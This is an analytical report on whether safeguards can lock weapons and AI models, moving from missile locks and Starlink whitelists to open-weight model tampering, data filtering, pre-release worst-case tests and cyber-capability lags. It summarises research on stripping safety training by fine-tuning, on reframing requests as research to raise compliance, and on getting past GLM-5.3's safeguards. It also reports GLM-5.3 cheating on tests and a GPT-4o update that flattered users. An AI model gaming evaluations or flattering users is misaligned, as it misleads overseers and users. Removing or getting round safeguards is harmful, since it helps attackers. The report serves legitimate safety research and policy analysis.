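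The Survey favours a lock that supplies data over one that gives a simple yes or no, wherever the lock is placed. A missile with a yes-or-no lock is complete and lacks only permission to fire. If the lock supplies data, the authorising message contains something the missile needs to hit its target, such as settings for its steering or fuse. Someone who removed the lock would have an incomplete weapon, like a group that has missiles but no gripstocks. The protection depends on keeping the data scarce, because if every missile of one model took the same settings, a single leak would unlock them all.

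Designers would also have to decide whether a missile should destroy itself after a wrong code. This would prevent a thief from trying again, but a soldier who mistyped the code would lose the missile.

### Does any portable missile have a lock now?

Governments asked for such locks long before the 2015 study. In 2003 the G8 agreed only to examine whether they were feasible. The Wassenaar Arrangement's clause goes further and states that producer countries "will implement" launch controls, but only in newly designed missiles and only as the technology becomes available. Under the clause, the features also "should not adversely affect the operational effectiveness" of the weapon for its legal user. A producer that doesn't want a lock can therefore argue that the technology isn't ready or that a lock would hamper soldiers.

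Twelve years after that clause, the Small Arms Survey found that no portable missile appeared to have a secure lock. Most producers, including the United States, had not introduced a new model since 2003, so the clause had rarely applied.

Poland, however, had already exported missiles with a lock of some kind. Its government told investigators that its Grom missiles have individual starting codes, according to a footnote quoted in TWZ's *Poland Sold Shoulder-Fired Anti-Aircraft Missiles With Coded Locks To Prevent Unauthorized Use*. The investigators had asked about Groms that Georgia bought in 2007 and that turned up in eastern Ukraine. The two findings are compatible if the Polish codes existed but were not secure, or if the Survey didn't know about them.

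The recovered weapons don't show how well the codes worked. Conflict Armament Research's *Weapons of the war in Ukraine* (2021) records one gripstock and two launch tubes from a delivery of 100 missiles and 16 gripstocks. One tube still held its missile. The other was empty and had a battery unit attached, and TWZ asked whether someone had bypassed the code. That is possible, but Georgian soldiers fired many of the missiles in 2008, presumably with the codes, and nobody has established who fired the missile from the empty tube, or when.

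Poland's newer missile, the Piorun, has the better-documented lock. A board member of its maker, Mesko, said in Defence24's *Polish Piorun MANPADS Exported to US and Provided to Ukraine* that the systems it exports carry an authorisation system that the manufacturer tightly controls. Mesko's product page, *PIORUN MANPADS*, says only that the weapon "can be equipped" with one. A Polish government research document for a planned helicopter version places a blocking module in the missile's guidance section, so Polish engineers seem to have accepted the difficulties of putting it there.

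At least one manufacturer now sells portable missiles with locks. The Polish magazine Altair lists the United States, Norway, Estonia, Latvia and Moldova among the Piorun's buyers. No independent test of the lock is public, and it is not known whether the lock was active on the Piorun that Ukrainian authorities found in a flat in 2022. Defence24's *3,000 Piorun MANPADS Delivered* reports that 3,000 have been made. Even if every one had a lock, they would equal only 0.6 per cent of the usual low estimate of 500,000 missiles worldwide.

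Other countries may have locks that they don't discuss. TWZ mentions evidence from the Dutch researcher Jos Wetzels that the CIA explored a control to limit where and when a missile would fire. It is unclear whether anyone used it.

### Why armies hesitate

The first concern is reliability, because a soldier facing a helicopter may die if a flat battery or a mistyped code keeps the missile locked. The army that pays for the lock takes on most of the risk and gets little of the benefit, since the lock protects airline passengers elsewhere.

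The Survey gives no price for a lock, although it says the support system would probably cause more trouble than the device. For comparison, the US Department of Homeland Security estimated that anti-missile equipment for about 3,600 American airliners would cost $43 billion over 20 years, or roughly $600,000 per aircraft per year. A lock is probably far cheaper, but the comparison makes locks look better than they are, because a lock on new missiles does nothing about old ones.

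Foreign buyers worry that the exporter could leave them without air defence during a quarrel if it keeps the equipment that renews the authorisation. But the exporter loses most of its control if it hands that equipment over, and a coup or a looted depot could then deliver both the missiles and the equipment to the wrong people. TWZ reports long-standing rumours that the United States can remotely ground the F-16 fighters it sold to Pakistan, and such rumours can put off buyers even if they are false.

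Codes and keys must also quickly reach small teams spread along a front. The easiest way to do that is to store them with the missiles, but a thief will then find both together. Whether the locks can withstand tampering remains disputed. In 2012 Anthony Cordesman, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, thought that a small, cheap chip could disable a missile in the wrong place. His colleague Aram Nerguizian expected whoever held the missile to find a way around the chip quickly.

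Even a perfect lock would help only against routes such as theft and battlefield capture, not against supply by state sponsors, who would hand over the codes with the missiles. State sponsors are apparently the main source of advanced missiles for armed groups in the Middle East and North Africa. An expiry date could still limit how long the missiles they supply keep working. It would have suited the Stingers in Afghanistan, which many guerrillas were saving for a later war, if the guerrillas had been willing to accept missiles that expired.

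### Personalised guns

Personalised or "smart" guns, which have been sold to the public, fire only for an approved user, whom they recognise by a fingerprint, a face or a token such as a watch. The main aims are to stop children from firing a parent's gun and to make stolen guns useless. Police are also interested because officers are sometimes shot with their own weapons, and Sandia studied the idea for them in the 1990s.

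Politics held back personalised handguns as much as engineering did. A 2002 New Jersey law required the state's dealers to sell only personalised handguns from three years after the first one went on sale anywhere in the country. This gave gun owners in other states a reason to keep the first model off the market. In 2014 the German company Armatix offered a small pistol that worked with a radio watch, but dealers in California and Maryland dropped it after protests. New Jersey softened the law in 2019 so that dealers would only have to stock an approved model alongside ordinary guns.

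In 2017 a security researcher showed that he could defeat the Armatix lock with cheap equipment. In 2023 another company, Biofire, began taking orders for a pistol that unlocks by fingerprint or face, at about $1,500. Personalised guns remain a tiny share of the guns in the United States, which has more guns than people, and no large police force is known to have adopted them.

A pistol is in some ways an easier case than a missile, because the owner can recharge it at home and doesn't need an authority to renew a code. If buyers still distrust the lock, armies will probably be harder to persuade. But a defence ministry can order locks for its whole army, as Poland's experience suggests, while private owners are free to refuse them. A personalised gun also doesn't stop its approved user from committing a crime with it.

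### Drone geofencing

Geofencing is software that keeps a drone out of certain areas. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of small drones, built it into its products in the 2010s. After one of its drones crashed on the White House grounds in January 2015, DJI issued an update that blocked flights over central Washington. In 2017 it also blocked flights over large parts of Iraq and Syria, where Islamic State was dropping explosives from small drones.

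The overall effect of geofencing is unclear, but it probably prevented many careless flights near airports, because most hobby pilots had no reason to bypass it. Any effect on Islamic State's attacks is impossible to isolate, because the group was already losing territory in 2017 and also assembled drones from parts that no company had geofenced. In Ukraine, both armies have flown large numbers of DJI drones with altered software, although DJI stopped selling to Russia and Ukraine in 2022.

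DJI dropped mandatory geofencing in much of Europe in 2024 and in the United States in January 2025. Pilots there now get a warning that they can dismiss. DJI argued that regulators hold the pilot responsible and had never required the restriction, and that geofencing had delayed emergency crews with a good reason to fly. Because no law required the lock, which DJI had added by choice, the company was free to remove it.

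### Starlink in Ukraine

Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX, offered much stronger control because a terminal is useless without the network. Ukraine's army depends on the service, but Russian troops used it too, with terminals that TechSpot says smugglers brought in through Central Asia. *What happened after Elon Musk took the Russian army offline* reports that a shop in occupied Kreminna sold terminals to soldiers from 2024. It also quotes a Ukrainian fighter who complained that the Russians replaced each destroyed terminal by the next morning.

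By early 2026 Russia was also mounting terminals on drones. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify The Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026) links this to heavier attacks on Ukrainian supply routes that January. As The Washington Times (2026) points out, SpaceX could not switch off service across the whole area without cutting off Ukraine too.

The first response, in place by 31 January, was to block terminals on the network that moved faster than 90 kilometres an hour, according to The Insider. This affected drones but not a terminal in a trench. On 2 February Ukraine announced the second, a whitelist that would let only registered terminals connect. Militarnyi's *Ukraine Begins Tracking Starlink Terminals to Disable Those Used by Russian Forces* explains that civilians could register at a public service centre and soldiers through DELTA, a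 military computer system. Soldiers did not have to sign private terminals over to their units. This mattered because only about half of Ukraine's 200,000 or so terminals had come through official channels, according to Kuragina (2026), in *Tethered to Starlink*.

On 1 February, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, wrote that the steps against Russian use seemed to have worked. Ukraine announced the whitelist a day later, so he can only have meant the earlier measures. Better evidence that the whitelist worked comes from Russian soldiers, one of whom complained in a message that almost nobody had internet any more.

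The effect on the fighting is less certain. bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026) cites a source in Ukraine's General Staff who reported fewer Russian assaults in some areas, but the General Staff had a strong interest in reporting success. Ukrainian troops attacked in the Zaporizhzhia region on 8 and 9 February. OSW's *Russians cut off from the Starlink system* (2026) describes a possible advance of 5 kilometres near Dobropillia, which some Ukrainian sources disputed. The timing alone doesn't prove that the cut-off caused any advance. Kolomychenko (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, did not think Starlink was irreplaceable for the Russian army.

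Eight months later, the same kind of control affected Ukraine. On 14 October, its drones began losing their connection to Starshield, SpaceX's military service, which the Pentagon pays for, at speeds above 160 kilometres an hour. Meduza's *How Ukraine’s military uses Starlink* (2026) reports that the limit fell the next day to between 60 and 80 kilometres an hour before rising again. The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026) reports that two American officials and a Western one told Reuters the order came from inside the White House. h.ua's *White House ordered limits on SpaceX Starshield service for Ukraine, sources say* (2026) reports that the White House called the problem a technical malfunction and that a senior official denied President Trump had asked for the limit.

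On the first day, recorded Ukrainian hits on Russian equipment were 71 per cent below the previous month's average. Kuragina takes the figure from Oko Gora, a project that counts strikes from public material. One day is a small sample, and units may have kept drones on the ground while they worked out the new limit, but the drop is large. One commander said his unit lost more than $1 million worth of drones on the first night.

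The Starshield speed restrictions ended on 24 October but were back by 12 November. On 15 November, President Zelensky said they were hampering the interception of Russian drones (PBS News, *Zelenskyy says Starshield restrictions threaten Ukraine’s energy defenses ahead of winter*, 2026). By late November they applied only over Russian-occupied territory, according to military sources in Myronyshena's *Starshield speed restrictions apply only to Russian-occupied territories* (2026).

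Buyers of lockable missiles fear this, and it gives any army a reason to find a substitute. Russia is building its own satellite network, Rassvet (Katola 2026: *Russia is building Starlink no foreign company can switch off*). Kuragina thinks an independent Ukrainian network would take years, and that the realistic course is to combine several communication channels and develop drones that need less human control. If a drone can finish its mission without a link, whoever controls the link can't stop it by cutting the connection.

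### Who holds the other half of the lock

Someone who steals a missile with a built-in lock has both the weapon and the lock. He can work on defeating the lock in private for years, and the manufacturer will not know or be able to improve the lock meanwhile. A smuggled Starlink terminal is different because it depends on SpaceX's satellites and computers. SpaceX could disable thousands of terminals within days without finding any of them, and could restore one that it had cut off by mistake. The host of a closed AI model can withdraw access to it in the same way.

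Expiring codes are a compromise between the two. If theft is equally likely at any point in a code's life, a stolen missile will keep working for half that life on average. That is two and a half years for a battery that expires after five years, but two days for a code that lasts four days. A shorter period protects better against theft, but it also makes it more likely that a crew cut off from its headquarters will have a weapon that doesn't work. Portable missiles are meant for soldiers who may be out of contact when an aircraft appears, so a lock that requires continuous contact is the least suitable protection for them.

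Anyone who downloads a model's weights also holds all of the safeguards trained into them. Someone who removes those safeguards can publish the altered file, and people who download it don't have to repeat the work, whereas the lock on each missile has to be defeated separately.

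## Experiments on safeguards built into open-weight models

A company that hosts a closed model can filter requests and answers, watch accounts for signs of misuse, ban users and correct mistakes. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its closed models, after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI published that August. People were soon downloading it more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI had no way to recall the copies.

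Only the results of training travel with the file, such as a tendency to refuse certain requests and any gaps in the model's knowledge.

A host's own safeguards are not perfect. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of reliably getting round the safeguards of four leading models to obtain help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The estimates differed by more than a hundredfold. FAR.AI found no general method that worked on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol for less than an estimated $14,000. A host that learns of such a method can block it for everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

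### The Tech Against Terrorism benchmark

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit, published the first benchmark devoted to terrorist misuse of AI. *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) summarises the pilot, in which testers put single questions to 27 models, most of them open-weight, and graded nearly 2,500 responses. About a third of the responses gave usable help beyond what a web search would easily find. The models refused fully in 57 per cent of cases, and in another 15 per cent they began with a refusal but then supplied the content.

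When the testers presented an otherwise identical request as research, compliance rose from 17 to 42 per cent. Many of the safeguards therefore depended on the user's stated purpose, which a model can't check. Protection also varied by subject, with models refusing roughly 80 per cent of requests about explosives but only around a third of those about edged weapons, improvised chemical weapons or obtaining firearms.

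Two of the 27 were open models whose safety training other people had removed. They complied with 89 and 100 per cent of requests. Both rates are far above the average, though they are approximate, since each model was asked only about 90 questions if the testers divided them evenly. Among models with their safeguards intact, open models were not consistently more or less compliant than closed ones. Anthropic's Claude and the Emirati model Falcon3 ranked safest.

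The pilot used only English and covered 26 of the 151 kinds of misuse that Tech Against Terrorism has listed. The organisation calls its results a conservative minimum because the testers never asked follow-up questions. That is reasonable for the requests they tried. The overall figure of a third is harder to interpret because it depends on which requests the organisation chose, and because the graders judged written answers, not whether anyone could act on them. The organisation paid for the pilot itself, so no sponsor shaped it. But it campaigns for developers to test for terrorist misuse and offers to help them do so, so it has an interest in the problem looking serious.

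In October the organisation reported on more than 130 models, three in five of which failed. CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* gives the definition of failure: a score below 90 out of 100, or a single complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This is a strict standard. Suppose a model has a 99.5 per cent chance of refusing each of 200 such requests. Its chance of giving at least one answer, and so failing, is:

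1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 63 per cent

The failures may therefore include some models that almost always refuse. Comparing one model before and after alteration is more informative. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 in its original form and about 3 after someone removed its safeguards, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). All the models in the test whose safeguards had been removed failed.

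The researchers also counted more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face that advertise uncensored or unprotected models, though some may be copies. They found no evidence that extremist groups were using the tested models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Hugging Face replied that it moderates content that breaks its rules, and that some of the report's recommendations could undermine open research. Meta pointed to its safety evaluations and its ban on harmful uses.

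### Why refusals come off

Training a model to refuse mostly changes when it answers and leaves its knowledge in place. Further training can therefore restore the answers without teaching the model anything dangerous. A refusal resembles a lock that only allows or blocks the firing of a missile, because the weapon behind it is complete.

Fine-tuning, or further training, proceeds in steps, each of which adjusts the weights after a small batch of examples. Attempts to remove ordinary safety training this way have consistently succeeded within dozens of steps, and even harmless fine-tuning can weaken it by accident. Some researchers have therefore tried to make the safeguards resist tampering. One approach simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights to make the attack less effective. Another, called circuit breaking, disrupts the internal activity that harmful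 requests would normally produce in the model.

Developers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. A review by Casper and colleagues found that when other researchers attack the same safeguards, the best last only several hundred steps. Methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *TamperBench*, compared 21 open-weight models under the same conditions. Five were versions of one Llama model to which researchers had added defences. The team altered each model in nine ways and ran 40 trials of each to find the most harmful result. They accepted a result only if the model's score on a general-knowledge test fell by no more than 10 per cent. A grader rated answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, according to whether the model complied and how specific and convincing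 its answer was.

In the worst case, every model scored above 0.74, including the five with added defences. Using the worst of many trials exaggerates what a careless attacker would achieve on a first attempt, but it is a fair measure of a determined attacker, who can also try many times and needs to succeed only once.

Removing a model's safeguards can also reduce its ability. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the 10 per cent limit, some models appeared more harmful but had lost so much ability that their answers might have been of little practical use. However, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI reduced gpt-oss's refusals to nearly zero while keeping its scores on general tests. Lost ability probably makes some of the stripped models in circulation less useful, but a developer can't rely on it as a safeguard.

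### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. The main experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), which trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words). Some models were trained on unfiltered data. For others, a filter first removed documents containing at least two terms from a list related to biological threats. In one version, a small classifier checked some of the flagged documents and restored those it classified as harmless. The strongest filter removed 8 to 9 per cent of documents, and even with the classifier, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

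The team then tested the models with multiple-choice questions about biology that is related to weapons but harmless in itself. On the original set of questions, always choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing, so the team dropped the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. The filtered models scored much lower than the unfiltered one on the removed subjects, and about as well on everything else.

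The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text, more than ten times what the competing defences withstood. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text didn't restore the missing knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

This is probably because refusing is one general behaviour that a few examples can reverse across many subjects, while knowledge consists of many separate facts that someone has to supply. For a similar reason, the Small Arms Survey preferred missile locks that supply data.

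This resistance is large compared with other defences but small in absolute terms. The 300 million tokens are about 0.05 per cent of the models' original training data, and the attack took about 17 hours on two specialised chips. O'Brien and colleagues accept that anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands. They expect good training material to be the main obstacle, because the dataset and tests they borrowed had cost more than $200,000 to make. A state could easily pay that, and some armed groups could too, but both would also need experts to judge the material.

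Filtering training data has worked better in some cases than in others. OpenAI roughly halved some of the biology data used to train gpt-oss, yet the model did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. This is compatible with filtering having worked elsewhere, because most facts still appear somewhere in the data after it is halved. The comparison is also loose, because the two models differed in other ways.

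Filtering might work less well on larger models if they can work out missing facts from related ones, but the evidence so far points the other way. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), Rathi and Radford trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) reports that filtering reduced the larger models' performance on the removed subject more than the smaller ones'. Rathi and Radford's largest model is still far smaller than current ones.

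Developers of specialised biological models already filter their training data. They left the genomes of viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants out of the data for Evo 2, and many viral proteins out of the data for ESM3-open. A virus in a genetic database is easier to identify than a dangerous paragraph on the internet.

The effect of filtering training data also depends on the subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering limits harmful abilities better when it removes a broad field of knowledge than when it targets a narrow behaviour. For example, models trained without toxic text have not been consistently harder to turn toxic. In cybersecurity, attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge, so removing it would harm both. Answering many of the requests in the terrorism benchmark, such as those about knives, probably takes little specialised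 knowledge that a filter could remove.

### Supplying the missing knowledge

Filtering a model's training data doesn't stop it from using facts that a user supplies in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and gave the models the relevant abstract with each question. The filtered models did well. Adding circuit breaking made them much worse at using the abstract, but no combination of defences worked when an attacker both retrained the model and supplied the text.

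How much this matters depends on what the model adds. A user who can find the right paper could read it himself, so the model may not help him much. But a novice may not know which paper to look for or how to apply it. Human experts search their own field better than novices do, and a model that lacks the background knowledge may also search poorly. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of whether large models have this weakness when they wrote their review. The usefulness of filtering could depend on the answer, because many models can now search the web.

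The team also tried teaching models false biology, hoping that false knowledge would be harder to correct than missing knowledge. The false documents added no clear protection beyond what filtering gave, and often raised the models' scores on tests of the dangerous subjects. The researchers suspect that the documents drew the models' attention to biology and helped them guess answers.

A host can make use of the same weakness by running a filtered model and giving a library of sensitive papers only to users it trusts, but the developer of an open-weight model can't control what its users add.

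### Worst-case tests before release

Because a developer can't rely on refusals after release, it can remove them beforehand and measure what the model can then do. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) examines whether an attacker could train the model to "High" ability in biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and whether its release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models. In biology, "High" means giving novices meaningful help in creating a known threat.

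Wallace and colleagues assumed a skilled attacker who had good data and more than $1 million to spend on computing but could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss to stop refusing, then trained it further in biology and cybersecurity and gave it access to the web.

| Area | What the altered gpt-oss achieved |
|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | Below OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one test, where it led by one point |
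| Biology, outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3, and 3 to 5 points above the open model DeepSeek R1 |
| Laboratory troubleshooting | Below human experts at finding errors in written procedures |
| Cybersecurity | Little gain from the extra training, and no success on simulated networks without hints |

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High". Its safety advisory group concluded that the altered gpt-oss was also below "High", and the company released the unaltered model.

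The comparison with other open models was unfavourable to gpt-oss in one respect, because the researchers altered only their own model, which probably overstated its lead. They may also have underestimated its abilities, since their training data was limited and their tools were simple. OpenAI also judged its own product against its own threshold. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel call such a standard a moving target in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* They add that DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks without presenting comparable tests.

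Tampering tests seem to be rare. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of the most downloaded model family from each of ten leading developers in 2025. Six developers mentioned choosing training data with safety in mind, but only gpt-oss came with published tampering tests, and none mentioned training models to resist tampering. The developers may have done work they didn't report.

Comparing each release only with the last can also hide a gradual rise. If five models in turn each scored 4 points above the one before, no single step would look large, but the total rise would be 20 points. Wallace and colleagues make this argument themselves and say that developers must also consider the absolute level of risk. Results also go out of date, because users can later combine the same weights with better tools or training data. OpenAI's study is good evidence about gpt-oss in August 2025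 but provides little evidence about the much stronger open models of late 2026.

### Tying weights to hardware or keys

Some researchers have proposed locking the weights themselves, so that the file would be useless without something its holder doesn't control. A permissive action link on a nuclear weapon works the same way.

With hardware locking, a model would run only on secure chips certified for it. Casper and colleagues doubt this would be practical for open-weight models, because it needs specialised equipment that smaller developers may not be able to afford. They expect it to help in niche uses at best. The lock would also have to hold on every machine, since a single extracted copy could spread like any other file.

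A second proposal uses homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with data that it can't read. The developer would publish an encrypted model and keep the only means of preparing requests for it, so every use would still depend on the developer. Existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, but gpt-oss-120b has thousands of times as many.

The developer could also publish most of a model and run the rest on its own servers. Every answer would then require repeated exchanges with those servers, which would slow the model down. In experiments on small models, attackers could easily reconstruct a small hidden part. Researchers don't yet know how much harder this becomes as the model and its hidden part grow.

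All these arrangements give up the main attraction of open weights, the ability to run the model independently. Casper and colleagues therefore treat them as possible stages before full release, during which a developer could watch how people use a model and still change its plans. Özcan and colleagues suggest that developers might give some future weights only to verified users for approved purposes. Without a working lock, any of those users could publish the weights.

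## Measurements of how soon open models match closed ones, and what running them takes

A group that wants a particular ability from an open-weight model must wait until a developer publishes a model that has it, and then needs chips to run that model. Researchers have measured this wait many times, and the size of the model's file determines how many chips the group needs.

### How researchers calculate the lag

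Capability lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of ability and an open-weight model matching it. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated it for releases since May 2024 from scores on an index by the testing company Artificial Analysis. For an open model with score S:

lag = date its weights became public − first date on which a publicly available closed model scored S or more

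Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 reached the same level. The lag was 95 days for Kimi K3, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 175 for Ergo, the leading American open model, which Amazon released on 1 December. It was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, so there is no steady trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page that collects the research group's findings, gives an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026.

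The 95-day lag for Kimi K3 also provides a check on Moonshot's own comparison. The lag runs from 23 April, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5, to the release of K3's weights, which suggests that K3 matched GPT-5.5. Moonshot had compared K3 with Fable 5, a stronger model from June.

Estimates differ partly because researchers count to different dates. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, although neither it nor the closed model it was compared with had changed. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). They put the lag at six to seven months, counting to October. Z.ai had published the weights in August, so counting to that date, as Raschka does, would give about four months.

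There can also be a large difference in ability even when the lag is short, if closed models have just improved sharply. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that in June GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index. This matched a closed model from 3.4 months earlier, but another closed model, Fable 5, already scored 60.

The scores are uncertain. Epoch AI gave the open model Kimi K2.6 a general score of 151.6, with an uncertainty range of 148.4 to 159.3. That range includes the scores of GPT-5 (150.0), from August 2025, and GPT-5.5 (158.2), which came out three days after Kimi K2.6. A lag in days for a single model is therefore less precise than it looks, and an average over several models is more reliable.

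### One model, several lags

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) covers two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from novice to expert level, and ten attempts at attacking a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A complete attack on the network has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

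On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In the network, it got only as far as the older Opus 4.5. AISI therefore estimates a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. It also can't tell whether GLM-5.2 stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

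The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) ran its own tests of GLM-5.2. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model matched Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity but overall matched only GPT-5.2, a model from December 2025.

| Test of GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| General index, yaroslavvb | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Short cyber tasks, AISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
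| Cyber tests, CAISI | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All tests together, CAISI | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network, AISI | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The measured gap also depends on the subject of the test. When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the model scored 93 per cent on a set of competition maths problems, slightly above the three-month-old GPT-5. On one cyber test it scored 51 per cent and GPT-5 scored 66. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) warns against judging every year's models by the same tests, since each benchmark suits the models of its time. Once open and closed models both get nearly everything right on a test, it can no longer detect a lag.

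Results also depend on how much computing the tester allows. The Decoder describes a study by Lyptus Research that measured the length of hacking tasks a model could manage by how many hours they would take a person. GPT-5.3 Codex went from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when its token limit rose from two million to ten million. The study put open models about 5.7 months behind closed ones. AISI did not make the special effort that a determined attacker would make to get the best out of the open models, and it thinks it slightly underestimated them.

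### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 together shortly before Moonshot published its weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) uses AISI's simulated network and ExploitBench, a test built on 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine. The figures below come from the assessment's text, except the 76 per cent figure and GLM-5.2's result for full code execution, which come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

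| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model achieved full code execution | 0 of 41 | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

Full code execution, the most serious result, lets an attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 failed to achieve it on any of the 41 flaws, but if those were a random sample of similar flaws, its true success rate could plausibly be as high as about 7 per cent.

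The average step understates what a patient attacker could do. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in ten attempts. If one in ten is its true rate, the chance of at least one success in 20 attempts is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

Against a real company, failed attempts might alert the defenders. The simulation had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

The agencies switched off the outer safeguards of the American models to measure their full ability. This comparison is right for estimating when an ability will spread beyond its developer's control, but not for judging what a criminal can use today. The public versions of the American models have their safeguards on, while Kimi K3's safeguards did not block any of the attacks it was asked to attempt. A criminal may therefore find a weaker model that always helps more useful than a stronger one that usually refuses.

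The reassuring part of the Kimi K3 result soon went out of date. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights for two weeks of safety work, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the model's ExploitBench score as 54.4 per cent, but this is the company's own figure, and its test conditions may differ from the agencies'. Independent testing by the security firm Irregular also found a large improvement. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the firm's best result for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

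Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that researchers at Anthropic got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Claude models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, GLM-5.3's developer, but Epoch AI's researchers met no refusals when they used the model to build attacks.

GLM-5.3 may look better than it is on some tests. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model broke instructions in a separate group of Irregular's tests. A grader who checks only the final answer would still give it full marks. But an attacker doesn't care whether the model followed the rules, so the cheating matters more for comparing models than for estimating danger.

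### Chips, rent and hosts

A model runs at a useful speed only if its weights fit in the chips' fast memory. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, or weights, according to Tunguz (2026), and its file takes up 1.56 terabytes. That is about 4.5 bits per weight, so Moonshot has already compressed it considerably. GLM-5.3's base model has 700 billion parameters, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. At the same number of bits per weight, it would take up about 390 gigabytes.

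| Nvidia chip | Memory | Chips to hold Kimi K3 | Chips to hold GLM-5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 80 GB | 20 | 5 |
| H200 | 141 GB | 12 | 3 |
| B300 | 288 GB | 6 | 2 |

These are minimum numbers, because the model also needs working memory for each request. Servers usually hold eight chips, so Kimi K3 would need two H200 servers. At an assumed rent of $4 per chip per hour, the cost would be:

16 chips × $4 = $64 an hour, or about $1,540 a day

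GLM-5.3 would fit on one such server, which rents for about $770 a day. Buying a server would probably cost a few hundred thousand dollars, but nobody needs to buy one for a week's work. Many criminal groups could pay the rent, and whichever of these two models is better at hacking needs a quarter of the memory the other does. Both facts count against Tse and colleagues' expectation that the danger from the largest open models would lie mainly with well-resourced actors.

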